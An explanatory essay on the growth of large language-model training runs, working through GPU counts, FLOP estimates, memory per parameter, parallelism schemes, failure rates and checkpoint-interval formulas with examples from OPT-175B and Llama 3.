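# How AI training grew from laboratory runs to industrial operations, and how open know-how for large runs spread

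## From a few GPUs for days to thousands for weeks

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until that output fits a large collection of examples. A training run is this whole process, from the first adjustment to the final saved model. Since the early 2010s, researchers have done most of this work on GPUs, graphics chips that suit neural networks because they carry out thousands of simple operations at once. A typical research run in the early 2010s used a few GPUs for days. The largest runs of 2026 use about a hundred thousand GPUs, joined by fast networks into one cluster, for weeks or months.

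Most of the growth has been in language models, particularly in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Companies keep most details of these runs private. An early exception is OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model that Meta trained in late 2021. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how they built it, and Meta also published the code and a 114-page logbook by the engineers who kept the run going. The run is small by present standards, but outsiders can check its figures.

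### One training step

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the forward pass, the GPUs run a batch of text through the model's layers, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The software compares those probabilities with the tokens that really came next and reduces the difference to one number, the loss, or prediction error. The backward pass works from the loss back through the layers and finds, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. These slopes are the gradients. Last comes the update, in which an optimiser moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is:

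new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

OPT-175B used a more complex update rule, AdamW, which also keeps running averages of each parameter's earlier gradients. Training was scheduled for 300 billion tokens at about 2 million per step, so the run needed around 150,000 steps.

Those steps cannot run at the same time, because each one starts from the parameters the previous step produced. Extra GPUs help only by sharing the work inside a step. In data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. At the end of the backward pass, the GPUs sum their gradients over the network in a collective operation, and every copy then makes the same update. If a copy missed the exchange, its parameters would diverge from the others', and the cluster would be training two different models.

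*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which thousands of GPUs together hold one copy of the model, and 10 to 20 such groups exchange gradients at the end of each step. A step takes about 20 seconds. The exchange cannot finish until all the gradients arrive, so a single GPU running five seconds late lengthens the step to 25 seconds for the entire cluster.

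A failed GPU is worse than a slow one because, in most large systems, it stops the whole job and every GPU has to go back to the last checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run's entire state: the parameters, the optimiser's averages and the position in the data. Meta's system writes one to permanent storage every 100 steps, or roughly every half-hour, so a full restart can lose about half an hour of every GPU's work. Salpekar and colleagues designed their system to avoid most such restarts by letting the healthy groups continue while the broken one recovers.

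### The growth in scale

A university group could have afforded to train either AlexNet or the original Transformer. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet, the image classifier that turned much of the field towards neural networks, on two gaming GPUs in five to six days (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They trained the larger version on one server with eight GPUs in three and a half days.

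Few university groups could have afforded to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model. The model's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), gives the type of chip and the total amount of arithmetic, but not the number of GPUs or the training time. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on up to 16,000 GPUs, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. That paper's failure statistics cover 54 days of pre-training, so the run lasted at least that long.

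| Run | Date | GPUs | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2 | 5 to 6 days |
| Transformer, larger version | 2017 | 8 | 3.5 days |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | not published | not published |
| OPT-175B | 2021–22 | 992 | about 2 months |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | up to 16,000 | at least 54 days |
| Meta, recurring training job | published 2026 | about 32,000 | not published |
| Meta, test of recovery from failures | published 2026 | about 98,000 | an experiment, not a full run |
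| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2026 | more than 100,000 | not published |

The last row is based on a press briefing. Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, reports that the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark called Astra the company's largest run and said its pre-training used more than 100,000 "DBUs", evidently a slip for GPUs. In the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, reports on the same briefing but gives the unit as GPUs and places the run at the Stargate data centre in Texas. Astra is probably the largest run that any company documented in 2026, though nobody outside OpenAI can be sure. OpenAI did not say how long the run took or how much computation it used, and Salpekar and colleagues mention models after Llama 3 405B that used between 100,000 and 200,000 GPUs.

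The number of GPUs rose about 50,000-fold from AlexNet to Astra. Training time rose far less, from under a week to two or three months, but Epoch AI, a research group that keeps statistics on AI models and computing, attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee also estimates that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could have done 23 runs of that size in a month. "Frontier-scale" therefore has to mean comparable with the largest runs of the same date, so a group that matches GPT-4 today has not reached the frontier.

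### How much arithmetic a run takes

Counting GPUs across fourteen years also mixes very different chips. The usual measure of a run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and a short rule gives it to a good approximation:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan and colleagues used this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four, because the software has to compute gradients both for the parameters and for the signals that pass between layers. For Llama 3 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the total in Meta's paper.

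For OPT-175B, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, but the closing entry in Meta's project log lists 4.30 × 10²³, over a third more. Recomputation explains the gap. To save memory, large runs often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. This second forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, raising the factor from six to eight.

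A more exact formula allows a check. Narayanan and colleagues, engineers at Nvidia and their collaborators, published it in 2021 in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*. For a model with l layers of width h, text sequences of s tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, training with recomputation takes, per token,

96 × l × h² × (1 + s/(6h) + V/(16lh)) FLOP

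OPT-175B has 96 layers of width 12,288, sequences of 2,048 tokens and a vocabulary of about 50,000. The term before the bracket comes to eight times the number of parameters, and the bracket adds 3%, nearly all of it for comparisons between tokens in a sequence. Over 300 billion tokens, the result is 4.30 × 10²³ operations, which matches Meta's total to three digits. So Meta's total includes recomputed forward passes but not steps that the team had to repeat after a crash.

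Dividing the total by the speed of the cluster gives the time. Zhang and colleagues report up to 147 teraFLOP/s (147 trillion operations a second) on each of 992 GPUs:

4.30 × 10²³ ÷ (992 × 147 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.95 million seconds ≈ 34 days

Training would take 33 days on the team's whole allocation of 1,024 GPUs. On one server with eight GPUs of the same speed, it would take 11.6 years, even if they could hold the model, which they could not. That is too long to wait, so training time alone makes a large cluster necessary.

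The speed in that calculation was measured, not taken from the chip's specifications. EleutherAI, a research collective that trains and publishes open models, warns in its guide to Transformer arithmetic that GPUs never reach their advertised speed in practice, least of all when many work together. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that goes into the arithmetic the model needs. Nvidia rates the A100, the chip that Meta used, at 312 teraFLOP/s for this kind of work, so 147 teraFLOP/s looks like 47% utilisation. But that share excludes recomputation, which is extra work done to save memory. If Meta included recomputation in its speed, as it did in its total, utilisation was nearer 35%. Many speeds are published without this detail, so a comparison between two clusters can be off by a third.

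The run would have taken thirty-four days if nothing had gone wrong. It took about two months because hardware failures and periods of instability repeatedly stopped it or sent it back to an earlier point.

### What makes a run industrial

Besides GPUs, a run of this size needs people on call, spare machines, live monitoring, a supplier, a budget and an end date. In these respects it is more like running an industrial plant than an experiment.

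*Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a course chapter that uses OPT-175B as its example, compares a three-minute student exercise with a 33-day run. Meta's team had 1,024 GPUs for three months. According to its logbook, leaving them idle cost $2,500 an hour, which is $60,000 a day and about $5.4 million over the three months. A student who finds a bug in a three-minute job can fix it and run the job again, but this ordinary research habit becomes expensive at Meta's scale. The team lost several early runs to an error in the code that splits layers among GPUs. The chapter recommends testing training code the way companies test the software they sell, with small automatic checks on every change, a rehearsal of stopping and resuming from a checkpoint, and a short trial on real data before the long job starts.

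Meta's team could not search widely for good settings either. On a small model, a researcher can try dozens of learning rates and keep the best. Instead of running such experiments, Zhang and colleagues took most of their settings from the GPT-3 paper, partly to reduce the risk of instability, and the starting values of the parameters from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's public training framework.

The OPT paper lists ten people under training and monitoring the largest model. According to the course chapter, they spent large parts of the day watching loss curves and machine status, and decided on the spot whether to pause, restart from a checkpoint, lower the learning rate or remove a server. Over the two months they swapped out more than 100 servers. The run used 992 GPUs and the allocation had only 32 more, or four spare eight-GPU servers, so the team depended on its cloud provider to keep supplying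 working replacements.

Training on 100,000 GPUs brings the same needs on a larger scale. Salpekar and colleagues found that getting replacements from Meta's internal cloud after a failure could take up to five minutes. Leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for that long wastes over 8,000 GPU-hours, nearly a year's work for a single GPU, so it is worth keeping some machines on standby. Their cluster also spans several buildings, so engineers had to plan the network between them along with the training code. They also had to test the software before the hardware was ready, so they built an emulator that ran the job's control logic on ordinary processors. With it they found that an early routine for determining which groups of GPUs were healthy would take nine seconds at full scale, too long for a job with 20-second steps. They cut it to 0.7 seconds before the GPUs were ready.

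### Weights, code and know-how

A group entering the field can get three things from earlier groups: model weights, code and know-how. Weights are the trained parameters, and anyone who downloads them can use and adapt the model without doing a large run. Code is the software that divides a model among GPUs and carries out the training steps. Know-how is what people need to choose settings, recognise trouble and keep the job running.

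Public debate about "open" AI mostly concerns the weights. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public. A fully open model also comes with its data or data recipe, its training code and its training records. OPT-175B fits neither description well. Meta let anyone download the smaller versions, with up to 66 billion parameters, but gave OPT-175B itself only to researchers who applied, under a noncommercial licence. Yet Meta told outsiders more about the training run than most makers of open-weight models have since. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) promised the full logbook along with the code, partly so that readers would see the "human overhead" of unstable training. In a later post, Meta AI again listed the notes and logbook separately from the weights and code,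 as material that might help newcomers to the field.

Only some know-how has been written down. Unwritten skill, called tacit knowledge, passes mainly through practice and personal contact. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". In the standard case study, *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None of them got one to work from written sources alone; those that succeeded had personal contact with people who had already built one.

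Zhang and colleagues explain why large training runs produce this kind of knowledge. A team makes many changes in a hurry during a run, and to learn which of them helped, it would have to repeat the run without each one, at a cost nobody will pay. Earlier papers generally left such changes out, probably for that reason. Zhang and colleagues also direct readers to the code for anything the paper omits, including details they "simply" failed to account for, which had reached the code without anyone thinking of them as knowledge.

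Logbooks put some of this into writing, and by 2026 parts of it had become teaching material. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), taught at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, allotted about 30 minutes to getting a run started and, after a break, about 60 mainly to keeping it running. Collins's evidence gives reason to doubt that 90 minutes of slides can replace the experience of sitting through a failing run, though the comparison is imperfect because a training run, unlike a laser, has source code that people can download.

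Even with good records, a team still needs GPUs. In September 2026, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) announced what it calls the largest open and live training run in history, with the code, experiments and logs all public. The Marin project depended on computing time donated by the foundation of Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Lori Huang. Only 23 billion of the model's 535 billion parameters are used to process any one token, so the rule of six applies to those 23 billion. With 18 trillion tokens planned, that gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times what the same rule gives for OPT-175B. Before Astra, the largest run Epoch AI knew of was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 200 times the Marin figure. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about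 fivefold a year since 2020.

That comparison may mislead by making computing power look like the only obstacle. Nobody gives a hundred thousand GPUs to a team that has never kept a thousand running, and hardly anyone learns to run a hundred thousand except at a company that owns them. Groups that lack either computing power or know-how therefore tend to lack both, so we can't tell from their absence at the frontier how much each one held them back.

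## What calculation says must change with scale

An engineer can calculate much of how a training run on sixteen thousand GPUs must differ from one on eight before renting any machines. Memory sets the smallest number of GPUs that can hold a model. Network traffic limits the ways to divide the model among them, and the failure rate determines how often the run has to save its state. The formulas are short and public, so a newcomer can learn this part from papers.

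### Memory

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters. As 16-bit numbers of two bytes each, they take up 3 GB, yet a GPU with 32 GB of memory could not train the model with the standard software of the time. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out where the memory went. In mixed-precision training, the usual method, GPUs do most of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers because it is faster. They also keep a 32-bit copy of every parameter, since many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number. The Adam optimiser, of which AdamW is a variant, adds two running averages, one of each gradient and one of its square. For each parameter, the GPUs therefore store:

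2 (parameter) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (32-bit copy) + 4 (first average) + 4 (second average) = 16 bytes

GPT-2 needs 24 GB for this state alone. A model with 175 billion parameters, such as GPT-3 or OPT-175B, needs 2.8 TB, which would fill 35 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

The figure of 16 bytes per parameter is a convention. Lockwood's *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier* examines a study that used that American supercomputer and assumed 24 bytes, partly because it kept gradients in 32 bits. Lockwood could account for only 14 of the 24. One copy of a trillion-parameter model needs 250 of Frontier's 64 GB GPUs at 16 bytes per parameter and 375 at 24.

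In practice, 35 GPUs would not be enough to train a 175-billion-parameter model, because none of these figures include working memory. The intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, take up more memory as the model or the amount of text in the batch grows. Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at about 60 GB for GPT-2 with 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens. Recomputing most of them instead of storing them reduces that to about 8 GB but adds a third more arithmetic. GPUs also need temporary buffers, which take 6 GB for GPT-2 if the software gathers all the gradients into one 32-bit block. Memory can also break up into pieces too small to use. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw jobs run out of memory with over 30% of it still free.

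### Copies and shards

Data parallelism does nothing about this problem, because every GPU holds a full copy of the model and all its state. But it requires only modest traffic between GPUs, which sum their gradients in two stages. In the first, called reduce-scatter, each GPU collects the total for one slice of the gradients. In the second, called all-gather, the GPUs share these totals until each has all of them. Each stage moves about as many numbers through a GPU as the model has parameters, however many GPUs take part. Much of this traffic can overlap with computation. Soumith (2024) explains in *How to train a model on 10k H100 GPUs?* that GPUs can exchange the gradients of one layer while they compute those of the layer before it.

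Batch size also limits how many copies of the model a team can train in parallel, even if it can afford more GPUs. Each copy needs at least one sequence of text per step, and OPT-175B's batch of 2 million tokens, in sequences of 2,048, has only enough for about 1,000 copies. A team can enlarge the batch, but Rajbhandari and colleagues note that beyond a critical size, which depends on the model and the data, larger batches slow learning down.

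The method that Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed, also called ZeRO, keeps data parallelism but removes the duplicate storage. The GPUs divide the optimiser's state among themselves, then the gradients as well, and finally the parameters. Applied to 175 billion parameters on 1,024 GPUs, their formulas give:

| What the GPUs divide | Bytes per parameter on each of N GPUs | Memory per GPU | Numbers moved per step |
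|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 2,800 GB | 2 × parameters |
| Optimiser state | 4 + 12/N | 702 GB | 2 × parameters |
| Optimiser state and gradients | 2 + 14/N | 352 GB | 2 × parameters |
| All state, including parameters | 16/N | 2.7 GB | 3 × parameters |

Dividing the optimiser state and gradients among GPUs adds no traffic. A GPU that updates only one slice of the model needs only that slice's summed gradients, which reduce-scatter already delivers. The all-gather then carries updated parameters instead of gradients.

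Dividing the parameters as well takes more coordination. PyTorch, the software library in which most researchers write their models, calls this version fully sharded data parallelism, or FSDP. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the sequence for each layer. The GPUs gather the layer's parameters from one another, run their own text through it, and discard the slices assigned to other GPUs. On the backward pass, they gather the parameters again, compute the gradients and reduce-scatter them. The second gathering increases traffic by half, which is a small increase for a thousandfold saving in memory.

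Sharding saves much less memory when there are few GPUs. A 70-billion-parameter model sharded across eight GPUs still needs 140 GB on each. Sharding also doesn't shrink the activations, because every GPU still computes whole layers for its own sequences, and the batch still limits how many GPUs can take part. The exchanges involve every GPU in the group, and their delay grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, according to *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes a PyTorch training framework. According to the same paper, sharding alone is often enough up to about 512 GPUs.

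### Dividing the computation

Beyond that point, several GPUs have to share the work on the same sequence. *Megatron-LM* (2019) distinguishes two ways to do this. Tensor parallelism, as it is now usually called, splits the operations inside a layer across GPUs, while pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different GPUs.

A Transformer layer has two main blocks: attention, which compares tokens with one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward block multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a simple non-linear function f, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B. Tensor parallelism cuts A into groups of columns and B into the matching groups of rows. With two GPUs, the output is

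f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each GPU computes one of the two terms alone, and the GPUs communicate only to add the terms. Splitting A by rows would also require communication before applying f, since f of a sum differs from the sum of the f's. The attention block splits just as easily because its "heads" work independently. Each layer then needs two sums across the group of GPUs in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

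Splitting a layer eight ways divides its parameters, stored state and arithmetic by eight, along with the activations inside the two blocks. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) added sequence parallelism, which also divides the activations between the blocks, by position in the text. The price is traffic. Narayanan and colleagues, whose formula for total FLOP matched Meta's figure for OPT-175B, also give the number of values each GPU exchanges per layer:

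8 × b × s × h × (t − 1)/t

Here b is the number of sequences processed together, s their length in tokens, h the width of the layer and t the number of GPUs that share it. For one 2,048-token sequence in a model as wide as GPT-3, split across eight GPUs, that comes to 176 million values, or 352 MB, per layer and 34 GB over 96 layers.

The GPUs can do little other work during this communication, since the next operation usually needs the sum. Adding GPUs to the group reduces each one's arithmetic but not its traffic, so communication takes a growing share of the time. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a server, where direct links between GPUs carry hundreds of gigabytes a second. Connections between servers are slower; Narayanan and colleagues, for example, used network cards of 25 GB a second. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used tensor parallelism to split a 40-billion-parameter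 model across two servers, the GPUs reached less than 5% of their peak speed. Since most servers hold eight GPUs, eight became the usual limit for a tensor-parallel group.

Pipeline parallelism sends far less data. In Lockwood's example, the first GPU takes layers 0 to 2 of a twelve-layer model, the second takes layers 3 to 5, and so on. Only the activations at each boundary cross the network, about 50 MB in each direction for the same GPT-3-sized sequence. But a GPU with late layers sits idle until the early layers have finished. To keep all the GPUs busy, the software cuts the batch into micro-batches and feeds them in one after another, so the first GPU starts on the second micro-batch while the next GPU handles the first.

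Some waiting remains. With p stages and m micro-batches, each stage has m units of work, but the batch takes m + p − 1 units of time, because the pipeline has to fill at the start and drain at the end. The idle time, as a share of useful working time, is

(p − 1)/m

With 8 pipeline stages and 8 micro-batches, the ratio of idle time to computing time is 7/8, so the GPUs are idle for nearly half the elapsed time. With 64 micro-batches, the ratio falls to 11%.

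More micro-batches can also take more memory, because GPUs that run every forward pass before the first backward pass must store the activations of all m micro-batches. If they alternate forward and backward passes, they store activations for at most p. Narayanan and colleagues then reduced the idle time by giving each GPU several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block. With v groups per GPU, the idle share falls to (p − 1)/(v × m), but traffic between stages rises by a factor of v.

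To combine the methods, they advise using tensor parallelism up to the size of a server, adding pipeline stages until the model fits, and using the remaining GPUs for copies of the model. The table gives five of the ten configurations they tested, with the 16-byte rule applied to each in the last column.

| Parameters | GPUs sharing each layer | Pipeline stages | Copies | Total GPUs | Stored state per GPU |
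|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 1 | 1 | 32 | 32 | 27 GB |
| 18.4 billion | 8 | 1 | 32 | 256 | 37 GB |
| 145.6 billion | 8 | 8 | 24 | 1,536 | 36 GB |
| 529.6 billion | 8 | 35 | 9 | 2,520 | 30 GB |
| 1,008 billion | 8 | 64 | 6 | 3,072 | 32 GB |

The models differ in size by a factor of 600, but the state per GPU stays between 27 and 39 GB in all ten configurations, which leaves at least half of an 80 GB GPU for activations and buffers. A beginner could get close to these settings with simple arithmetic. Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor mix of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed.

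Mixture-of-experts models need a further kind of division. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes their feed-forward block as a set of alternative networks, or experts, of which each input uses only a few. The GPUs still have to store all the experts. The Marin project's model has 535 billion parameters, which take up 8.6 terabytes at 16 bytes each. Expert parallelism places different experts on different GPUs, so in every mixture-of-experts layer each token's activations travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and back. How evenly this spreads the work depends on which experts the model learns to use, so no formula can predict how long GPUs will spend waiting.

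### One model on 16,384 GPUs

Meta's Llama 3 405B combines most of these methods, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives enough detail to check the arithmetic. For most of pre-training, Meta divided the cluster as follows:

8 GPUs per layer × 16 pipeline stages × 128 copies = 16,384 GPUs

Running a separate copy of the model on each GPU could not have used the whole cluster, because a step of 16.8 million tokens, in sequences of 8,192, contains only 2,048 sequences, or one for every eight GPUs. With 128 copies, each copy processes 16 sequences per step.

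One copy of the model takes 128 GPUs, or 16 servers. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs 6.5 terabytes, so each GPU would hold 51 GB. Meta also divided the optimiser state and gradients among the 128 copies, which by the same rule reduces the figure to about 7 GB. The real figure was somewhat higher because Meta added up gradients in 32 bits. This saving and a more careful pipeline left enough memory to train on 8,192-token sequences without recomputing activations, which would have added a third to the arithmetic.

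If each micro-batch is one sequence, 16 stages share 16 micro-batches, and the idle share without interleaving would be 15/16. Meta interleaved the layers to reduce it. The model has 126 layers rather than 128 because the engineers removed one from each end to balance the load, which left the first group of layers with only the input table and the last with only the output calculation. Each group must therefore have been one layer deep, with eight groups per GPU, which lowers the idle share to 15/(8 × 16), or 12%. On 8,192 GPUs, half as many, each copy would get 32 sequences from the same total batch, and the idle share would be 6%. Meta measured 43% utilisation on 8,192 GPUs. The larger idle share on 16,384 should cut that to just under 41%, and Meta measured 41%.

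Meta assigned the fastest connections to the methods that need them most. Tensor parallelism stayed inside the server, pipeline stages communicated across the network, and the 128 copies of the model could be furthest apart because they can exchange data in the background. Each GPU holds about 3.2 billion parameters, so it must send roughly 19 GB per step to the matching GPUs in other copies. That takes 0.4 seconds at the network's full speed of 50 GB a second, while the whole step lasts about six seconds.

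Late in pre-training, Meta lengthened the sequences to 131,072 tokens, and the activations of one sequence became too large for a GPU. Meta added context parallelism, which split each sequence among 16 GPUs, and reduced the number of copies of the model from 128 to 8. Attention relates each token to all earlier ones, so later parts of a sequence require more work. To balance the load, Meta cut the sequence into 32 chunks and gave each GPU one from the front and the matching one from the back. Before computing attention, each GPU collects the data it needs from the other GPUs' chunks. This traffic grows in proportion to the sequence length, while the arithmetic grows with its square, so the exchange matters less for longer sequences.

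Even with formulas for all of this, Meta's engineers found it hard to choose the best combination. They wrote one program to estimate memory use and another to predict speed, and tried configurations in those first.

### Time between failures

Suppose that every GPU fails at random, at the same constant rate and independently of the others. Since one failure stops the whole job, the rates add up:

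time between failures for N GPUs = time between failures for one GPU ÷ N

During Llama 3's pre-training on 16,384 GPUs, an unexpected interruption occurred every 3.1 hours on average. Multiplying the two numbers gives an average of about 50,800 hours, or 5.8 years, between interruptions for one GPU together with its share of the network, servers and software. At that rate, eight GPUs should run for about 264 days between interruptions. If the average gap is M, the chance of at least one interruption in a time t is 1 − e^(−t/M), which is about 2% for a five-day run on eight GPUs.

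A researcher could work for years on one server, regard crashes as bad luck, and reasonably plan to restart by hand. On 16,384 GPUs, even if the hardware is just as reliable, the chance of getting through a day without an interruption is about 1 in 2,300. Restarting by hand is unworkable at that scale.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, tested the rule on 11 months of jobs at Meta. The average time to failure was 47.7 days for jobs on 8 GPUs and 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024, so jobs with 128 times as many GPUs failed about 145 times as often. That supports the proportional rule, but 47.7 days is far below the earlier figure of 264 days. The calculation therefore needs a failure rate from the cluster in question, though the two studies also counted failures differently.

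In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) extrapolated the Llama 3 failure rate to larger machines and calculated a failure every 30 minutes on 96,000 GPUs and every five minutes on 600,000. At the Llama 3 rate, the system in Meta's test on about 98,000 GPUs would get from one half-hourly checkpoint to the next without a failure only about one time in three. If every failure sent the whole job back to the last checkpoint, most of the work between checkpoints would be lost.

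### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely wastes work when something fails. Let C be the time for which a save holds up training, T the interval between saves and M the time between failures. Saves take up a share C/T of the run. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so repeated work takes up T/(2M). The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

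T = √(2 × C × M)

*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) traces this formula to a 1974 paper by Young. Daly refined it in 2006, and engineers usually call the result the Young–Daly interval. For a 60-second save and 3.1 hours between failures, the interval is 1,157 seconds, or about 19 minutes. Saving then takes 5.2% of the time and repeated work another 5.2%, a loss of about 10% before restart time. A ten-minute restart after each failure adds about 5%. Meta reports over 90% effective training time for Llama 3, so its checkpoints must have paused the GPUs for less than a minute each.

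Teams still use the formula. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter open model Ling-1T, gives its own derivation in terms of failures per day and reports saving every 48 minutes. If that interval was optimal and the cluster failed once a day, each save would have taken 48 seconds. *Leto* (2026), a study of recovery methods, measures the time lost to a save as the extra length of a training step that includes one. That is the right quantity, because copying the state from GPU to ordinary memory may take seconds while the slower write to disk continues in the background.

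A run loses little extra time when its checkpoint interval misses the optimum. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a South Korean run on 60 servers, or 480 GPUs, with 56.2 hours between abnormal stops. A save took an estimated 18 seconds, which makes the best interval between saves 45 minutes. The team saved every 134 minutes, three times as long. According to the formula, this raised the time lost from 1.3% to 2.2% of the run. Later, with longer sequences, the team saved every 82 minutes against an optimum of 58, and the time lost was within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum. Loading the state and data after a restart took 33 minutes on average. At one restart every 56 hours, that takes up another 1% of the run, almost as much as the best possible checkpoint schedule.

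Each of these losses grows with scale. Using four times as many GPUs halves the best interval between saves and doubles the loss from saving and repeated work. The loss from restarts grows faster still, because all the GPUs have to set up their connections again. Lee and colleagues expect restart time to rise at least in proportion to the number of GPUs. Doubling the number of GPUs also halves the time between failures, so it would quadruple the ratio of restart time to working time.

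The 2024 paper on availability gives a version of the formula that includes the restart time R:

T = C + √(C² + 2C(M + R))

With a 60-second save and a ten-minute restart, a 16,384-GPU run would make progress 86% of the time at best. At 98,000 GPUs and the same failure rate per GPU, that drops to 61%, even if restarts take no longer. Changing how often the run saves can't recover that loss, so engineers have to shorten the saves, speed up the restarts or avoid restarting every GPU.

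Lee and colleagues propose a way to avoid most restarts. Each group of GPUs also holds shares of other groups' data, so the remaining groups can compute any gradients missing when one fails. This requires two to three times the normal arithmetic per step. Nobody has a cluster of 600,000 GPUs to test the method on, but in their simulations of up to that size, training still finished 40 to 50% sooner than with full duplicates of every group.

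### What the formulas leave out

The failure model assumes that failures are independent, but real failures come in groups. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) warns that the Young–Daly interval is only a rough guide, since it also assumes a constant failure rate and saves that are short compared with the time between failures. In the South Korean run, one server broke down three times in six weeks and another twice in a day. A job that restarts on a defective server may fail again within the hour, whatever the cluster's average time between failures. Calculation can't identify that server or predict how long people will take to find it.

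Slow machines, or stragglers, don't appear in the failure count, and they are hard to find because they keep working and report no error. Suppose each GPU has a 1 in 10,000 chance, an invented figure, of being slow in a given step. Fewer than one step in a thousand would be slowed on eight GPUs, but about four in five would be on 16,384. A team would have to measure the real rate on its own cluster.

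Other faults appear only on larger clusters. The South Korean team's early tests went well, but on 60 servers the job took more than eight hours to load its data, which should have taken minutes. Each server's traffic looked normal. The training software was meant to read large continuous blocks, but the requests reached the storage system as many small scattered reads, and 60 servers together overwhelmed the part that keeps track of files. Engineers from several companies found the cause only after comparing their measurements. They gave each GPU process its own data files and changed some storage settings, which cut the loading time to under eight minutes. Nobody could have predicted the problem from bandwidth estimates, because the network had spare capacity, and it would not have appeared in a test on two or four servers.

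Finally, every formula here assumes that each completed step is useful, but a run can complete steps without the model learning. Using more GPUs does not necessarily make this problem worse. Instability repeatedly forced the OPT-175B team to return to earlier checkpoints, while Meta reports that Llama 3 405B, trained on 16 times as many GPUs, had few loss spikes and needed no intervention to correct them.

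Dividing a model differently can affect learning, because computers round numbers and the order of additions slightly changes the result. Meta's engineers found several such errors in Llama 3 by comparing loss curves from different arrangements of the same model. Hardware faults can also affect learning. Soumith describes memory bits that flip at random and make the loss explode for no visible reason. These flips also happen on small clusters, but so rarely that hardly anyone notices. When the loss suddenly spikes on a large cluster, engineers have to consider a faulty chip as well as bad data or too high a learning rate, and they may not be able to identify the cause from the loss curve alone.

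## What speed tests show about using thousands of GPUs

Engineers can calculate whether a model fits on a cluster, but they have to measure how fast it will run. In a typical speed test, they train the model for a few dozen steps and time them. They add GPUs while keeping the model and batch the same in a strong-scaling test, but enlarge the model or the batch along with the cluster in a weak-scaling test. Strong scaling is harder because each GPU has less to compute between network exchanges. It is also closer to real training, where the batch can't keep growing.

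### Megatron-LM on up to 3,072 GPUs

*Megatron-LM*, a 2019 Nvidia paper, describes training an 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs. Each GPU ran at 76% of the speed of a single-GPU baseline. That baseline reached 30% of the chip's peak, so the full job ran at about 23% of peak.

Two years later, Narayanan and colleagues tested a much extended version on Selene, an Nvidia supercomputer with A100 GPUs. A 1.7-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs ran at 137 teraFLOP/s per GPU, and a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs ran at 163, or 52% of peak. The higher speed per GPU came from the larger model rather than the additional GPUs, because GPUs handle large matrix multiplications more efficiently than small ones. The 52% includes the work of recomputing activations. Without that work, utilisation was about 39%.

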